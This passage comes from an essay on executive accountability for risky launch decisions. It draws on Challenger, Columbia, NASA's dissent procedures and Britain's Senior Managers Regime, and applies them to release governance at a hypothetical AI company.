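He and Mulloy did telephone Aldrich at about 11:30 that night. Mulloy told him that rough seas were keeping the recovery ships away, so NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes, but didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich, who managed the whole programme, therefore didn't know about the danger to the crew a few hours before the launch.

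NASA's written launch criteria help to explain this odd choice. They required a discussion if the weather in the recovery area was bad, but they set no limit for seal temperature. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were a Level III issue, that his level had resolved it, and that no criterion had been broken. An AI company that lists what staff must escalate faces the same risk, because staff may reasonably assume that they can decide anything not on the list themselves.

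William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre where Mulloy worked, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had objected and that the matter was settled. He was outside the chain of people who approved launches, and he told neither Aldrich nor Moore. The Presidential Commission noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the telephone conference. There was also no safety specialist on the team that managed the countdown.

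Moore and Aldrich knew about the launch and had the power to stop it, but they had not seen the safety evidence. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said afterwards that NASA would not have launched if its leaders had known about it. That may well be true, but most people would say the same after such an accident.

The handling of ice on the launch pad gives some reason for doubt. At 9 a.m. on launch day, a vice president of Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part that carried the crew), told Aldrich's team that his company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly", because nobody knew where the ice would go. Aldrich had also heard that, by NASA engineers' calculations, falling ice would miss the orbiter, and he went ahead. The ice did not cause the accident, and the Presidential Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous. It still called the decision questionable, because NASA seemed to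 want proof that launching was unsafe. The warning reached a senior person but had little effect because nobody had plainly said "no".

### Vaughan's rival explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident as a case of misconduct but came to reject that view, as she describes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She worked from the investigators' interviews and more than 122,000 pages of NASA's archived documents. In the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that actions she had believed violated NASA's rules had followed them exactly.

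The Challenger investigators were angry that Mulloy had "waived" a constraint, because they thought he had ignored it. According to Vaughan, a constraint at NASA meant that a part needed an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that staff had done the review and allowed an exception. One investigator was also shocked to find the phrase "acceptable risk" in the booster documents, but NASA used it in the documents for every part of the shuttle.

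In Vaughan's account, the danger grew through many careful decisions. Engineers found damage after a flight, analysed it and judged it acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, that amount of damage became the standard for judging the next case. She calls this the "normalization of deviance". The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the earlier assessments.

Suppose, for example, that Larch's assistant gives dangerous advice in 1.5% of trials and the company accepts that rate. Staff then accept each new version if its rate is no more than 1.5 times the previous version's. Over four updates, the rate could rise to 2.3%, 3.4%, 5.1% and then 7.6% without anyone approving an increase that looked alarming. A fixed limit of 3% would have stopped the second update.

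Vaughan also describes how arguments that lasted a whole day at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached senior people at the top review, with the doubts removed. She calls this "structural secrecy" because no one had to hide anything. Aldrich similarly testified that later reports mentioned O-ring erosion only to say that it had happened again and was not a concern.

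She also points out that 15 working engineers took part in the telephone conference, but the investigators took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. That may be correct, but some of those who stayed silent evidently agreed with the decision.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years of flying with damaged seals better than it fits the last night. Reinartz chose not to pass specific advice on to Aldrich, and culture doesn't fully explain that choice. Boisjoly told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Her work still matters for anyone who wants to use punishment to make executives more attentive. The threat of a fine may deter a manager who knows he is breaking a rule, but it does much less to one who has followed every rule and sincerely believes the risk is normal. Someone else has to look at the whole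 series of exceptions and ask whether the limit has moved.

### Did NASA's reforms hold?

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the boosters and set up a new safety office at headquarters. It then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. In January 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for military cameras to photograph the damage, but managers turned the requests down. Columbia broke up on its way home, and all seven people on board died.

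The Columbia accident closely resembled Challenger. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers again had to prove the danger before anyone would look for it. NASA was also trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by a fixed date, 19 February 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

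The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) criticised the programme's safety staff for staying silent, because they could not act as a check on managers without speaking up. It blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam strike, according to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. The new safety office NASA set up after the Challenger disaster had evidently not been enough. "It didn't get fixed last time," one board member said in Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*.

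The board's conclusions are not independent support for Vaughan, because she worked on the investigation and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents (*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, 2006).

NASA then made two changes that matter more for release decisions. One was independent technical authority, which gives engineering, safety and medical specialists their own chain of command up to the head of NASA. Their pay doesn't come from the project they are checking. A project manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement needs the agreement of someone whose budget doesn't depend on the launch date.

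The other change was a formal procedure for dissent. A member of a NASA team can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. If someone formally dissents, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take them together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency. Under this procedure, Boisjoly's objection could have reached NASA headquarters even if he had not persuaded his own managers.

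The changes had an early test. An independent group cited by BTW Media judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it had to address before flying again. The first flight, in July 2005, shed another large piece of foam. In June 2006, before the next flight, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both said "no-go" over the remaining foam. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, heard them out and decided to launch anyway. The two men recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went safely.

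Griffin's decision passes all four tests of senior scrutiny, but the two officials best placed to judge the danger had voted against him, which shows how limited the tests are. A safe flight doesn't prove him right either. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without an accident, but even at its earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, it would have had about a 68% chance of doing so.

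### The Senior Managers Regime

NASA worked on getting warnings to the right person, while Britain's banking reform dealt with people who claimed no warning had reached them. In 2013 a parliamentary inquiry complained that top bankers had escaped blame for scandals by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority enforces it with the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

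A regulator must approve a bank's senior managers before they take up their posts. For each one, the bank must submit a statement of responsibilities, a short document that lists what that person will answer for. It also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that gaps and overlaps are visible. The bank itself must certify every year that staff below this level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

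Senior managers also have a duty of responsibility. A regulator can act against one if it shows three things:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the requirement before it took effect, so the regulator now has to prove that they did not. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

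Senior managers at banks may delegate, and a large bank could not function if they didn't. But the rules require them to choose a suitable person and supervise the work effectively, and they remain responsible for it. If Larch were a bank, its chief executive could still let the product manager handle the April release. If the assistant then injured someone in breach of a rule, she would have to explain why she had chosen a man who was about to leave for a trade fair, what she had told him to report, and when she had last checked.

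OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, doesn't say what the chief executive still has to do after designating someone else to decide.

### The TSB case

TSB's change of computer system in April 2018 is probably the closest that banking has come to a bad software release. The British bank moved about five million customers to a new platform over a weekend. The data arrived safely, but the platform could not cope, and up to 1.9 million people had trouble reaching their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022.

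In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. TSB had left much of the work to a sister company, and Abarca had relied on that company's assurance that it was ready without doing enough to check it. The regulator did not accuse him of dishonesty or of wanting to hurry. An executive who approves a launch on the basis of a slide marked "safety: on track" makes the same mistake of accepting someone else's conclusion without seeing the evidence needed to judge it.

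The case shows that a regulator can fine a particular person over work he delegated, although his fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's. But this took five years, and the regulator could rely on existing rules about how banks must supervise their suppliers.

### Has the regime changed how managers behave?

The Prudential Regulation Authority's December 2020 evaluation of the regime relied heavily on firms' own accounts. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving how individuals behaved. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and there was no similar group of banks outside the regime to compare them with. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority found that many firms struggled to explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

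A stronger study could have used the regime's staggered start. Banks joined in 2016 and most other firms in 2019, so researchers could have compared complaints, near misses and reported errors in the two groups between those years. The comparison would have needed care because different kinds of firm have different problems, but it would have tested managers' actions and not only their opinions.

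Regulators have rarely enforced these rules. The first well-known case came in 2018, when they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns. That case was about his own conduct, not his supervision of other people. Enforcement may be rare because managers fear the rules and behave better, or because regulators find it hard to prove that a manager's steps were unreasonable. If the second explanation is right, the fear may fade.

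In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators also proposed changes to the regime, aiming eventually to halve its burden on firms. The first set, which the regulators planned to finalize in 2026, would give firms more time to arrange temporary cover for a senior manager and remove some duplicate certification. A later set, which needs legislation, would let firms make more senior appointments without prior approval. The proposals keep the duty to take reasonable steps. Keeping that duty while requiring fewer approvals seems sensible, because naming who is responsible takes little work compared with vetting every appointment.

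### Proposals for AI companies

Jonas Schuett, who researches AI governance, has suggested that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence" model that many banks use. It divides risk management among three separate groups, and the right-hand column applies it to Larch.

| Group | Job | At Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who run the business | Own the risks that their work creates | The executive in charge of the assistant |
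| Risk specialists | Advise the managers and challenge them | A chief risk officer with no product to sell |
| Internal auditors | Check whether everyone else's work is any good, and tell the board | A small team that the chief executive can't reorganise |

The EU Code of Practice divides up responsibility in a similar way. Schuett has argued separately that companies trying to build AGI need internal auditors. He thinks they could find practices that don't work, give directors an accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. An auditor who reported to OpenAI's directors in 2022 might have found the missing approval for Microsoft's test in India. Schuett admits that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits, that auditors slow a company down, and that their usefulness depends heavily on who they are.

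Many banks already had three lines of defence when they got into trouble, which is a reason to be more sceptical of the model. The parliamentary inquiry of 2013 thought it had given them a misplaced sense of security. Responsibility had become blurred, and risk staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money. The Senior Managers Regime, which assigned each responsibility to one person, was partly a response to this weakness.

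*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. Under its proposal, every major risk would have a risk owner, a senior manager personally responsible for managing it. A chief risk officer would run the process and challenge the owners, but would own no risks, so that nobody checks their own decisions. Internal auditors would report to a committee of the board. The company would also keep a register listing each risk, its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and the next steps.

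They connect this to measurements agreed in advance. In one invented example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test needs a certain level of protection against theft, to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. A company that can't reach that level has to pause. Most of this work would happen before the main training run, when no release date is near and it is easier to be honest about what would be unacceptable. Larch's managers would have found it much easier in January than on 13 April to agree that an unexplained failure on machine guards meant a delay.

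Campos and colleagues concede that nobody can yet translate a test score into a probability of harm with much confidence. The owner in their example would be signing for an estimate of 1% when the true probability could easily be 0.1% or 10%.

### What AI companies lack

That uncertainty reflects a difference in data. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Regulators can check parts of such a claim against a huge number of flights. NASA had far less data on the O-rings, but its engineers could at least recover the boosters and inspect the seals. An AI company can count how often a model gives a rude answer, but not catastrophes that haven't happened, and each new model may behave differently from the last.

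Britain's regime also depends on standards that existed before managers could be fined. Abarca was answerable because TSB had broken rules on supervising suppliers, and other banks' practices gave some idea of what a competent manager would do. Under California's SB 53, AI companies write much of their own standard, so personal fines would presumably give executives even more reason to promise little.

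The third thing missing is an outside supervisor. Britain's banking regulators can refuse an appointment, demand documents and interview staff at any time. By contrast, METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's July break-in on terms OpenAI set. Without a supervisor, a risk owner answers to the chief executive, which is little help if the chief executive wants to hurry.

Several measures need none of these. Larch could immediately name one executive for each kind of release, adopt NASA's procedure for dissent, and send its board a list of every exception staff have made to a safety limit. Mulloy's six consecutive waivers would have stood out on such a list, even to a director who knew nothing about O-rings. These measures work best against honest inattention. They do less about a leader like Griffin, who listened to the objectors and then overruled them.

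### What answerability costs

People who fear blame write things down to protect themselves. NASA already had plenty of paperwork before Challenger, and the manager of the booster project told Vaughan that his staff were "getting buried under all this stuff" as launches became more frequent. He spent more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster would sink if its parachutes failed, and losing one was expensive. More paperwork would probably have left him even less time for the O-rings.

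The time required depends on how many decisions the rule covers. If three people at Larch each spent two hours documenting each of its 500 yearly releases, that would take 3,000 hours, nearly two people's full-time work. If the rule covered only the 104 cases that staff escalate under the more cautious threshold, the total would fall to 624 hours. Repairs would need an exemption, because a manager who could be fined for approving a bad fix but not for leaving a fault alone would be tempted to wait.

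Extra signatures can also make each signer less careful. Suppose one executive who knows she alone is responsible catches 80% of serious problems. Larch replaces her with four executives. Each assumes the others have read the papers, and so catches only 30%. Together they catch 76%, assuming they make their mistakes independently. If all four read the same summary, they will tend to miss the same problems. People at several levels signed for the Challenger launch, and the O-ring problem was missing from the papers at every level.

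Personal liability could give an executive a reason to avoid learning about problems. An email describing three bad trials might become evidence against her, so she may hint that she would rather not receive such emails. The British duty partly deals with this because it covers what a manager should reasonably have done, which includes finding out. A company can go further by punishing concealment more severely than mistakes, so that the tester who sends the email and the executive who reads it are both safer than if they had kept quiet.
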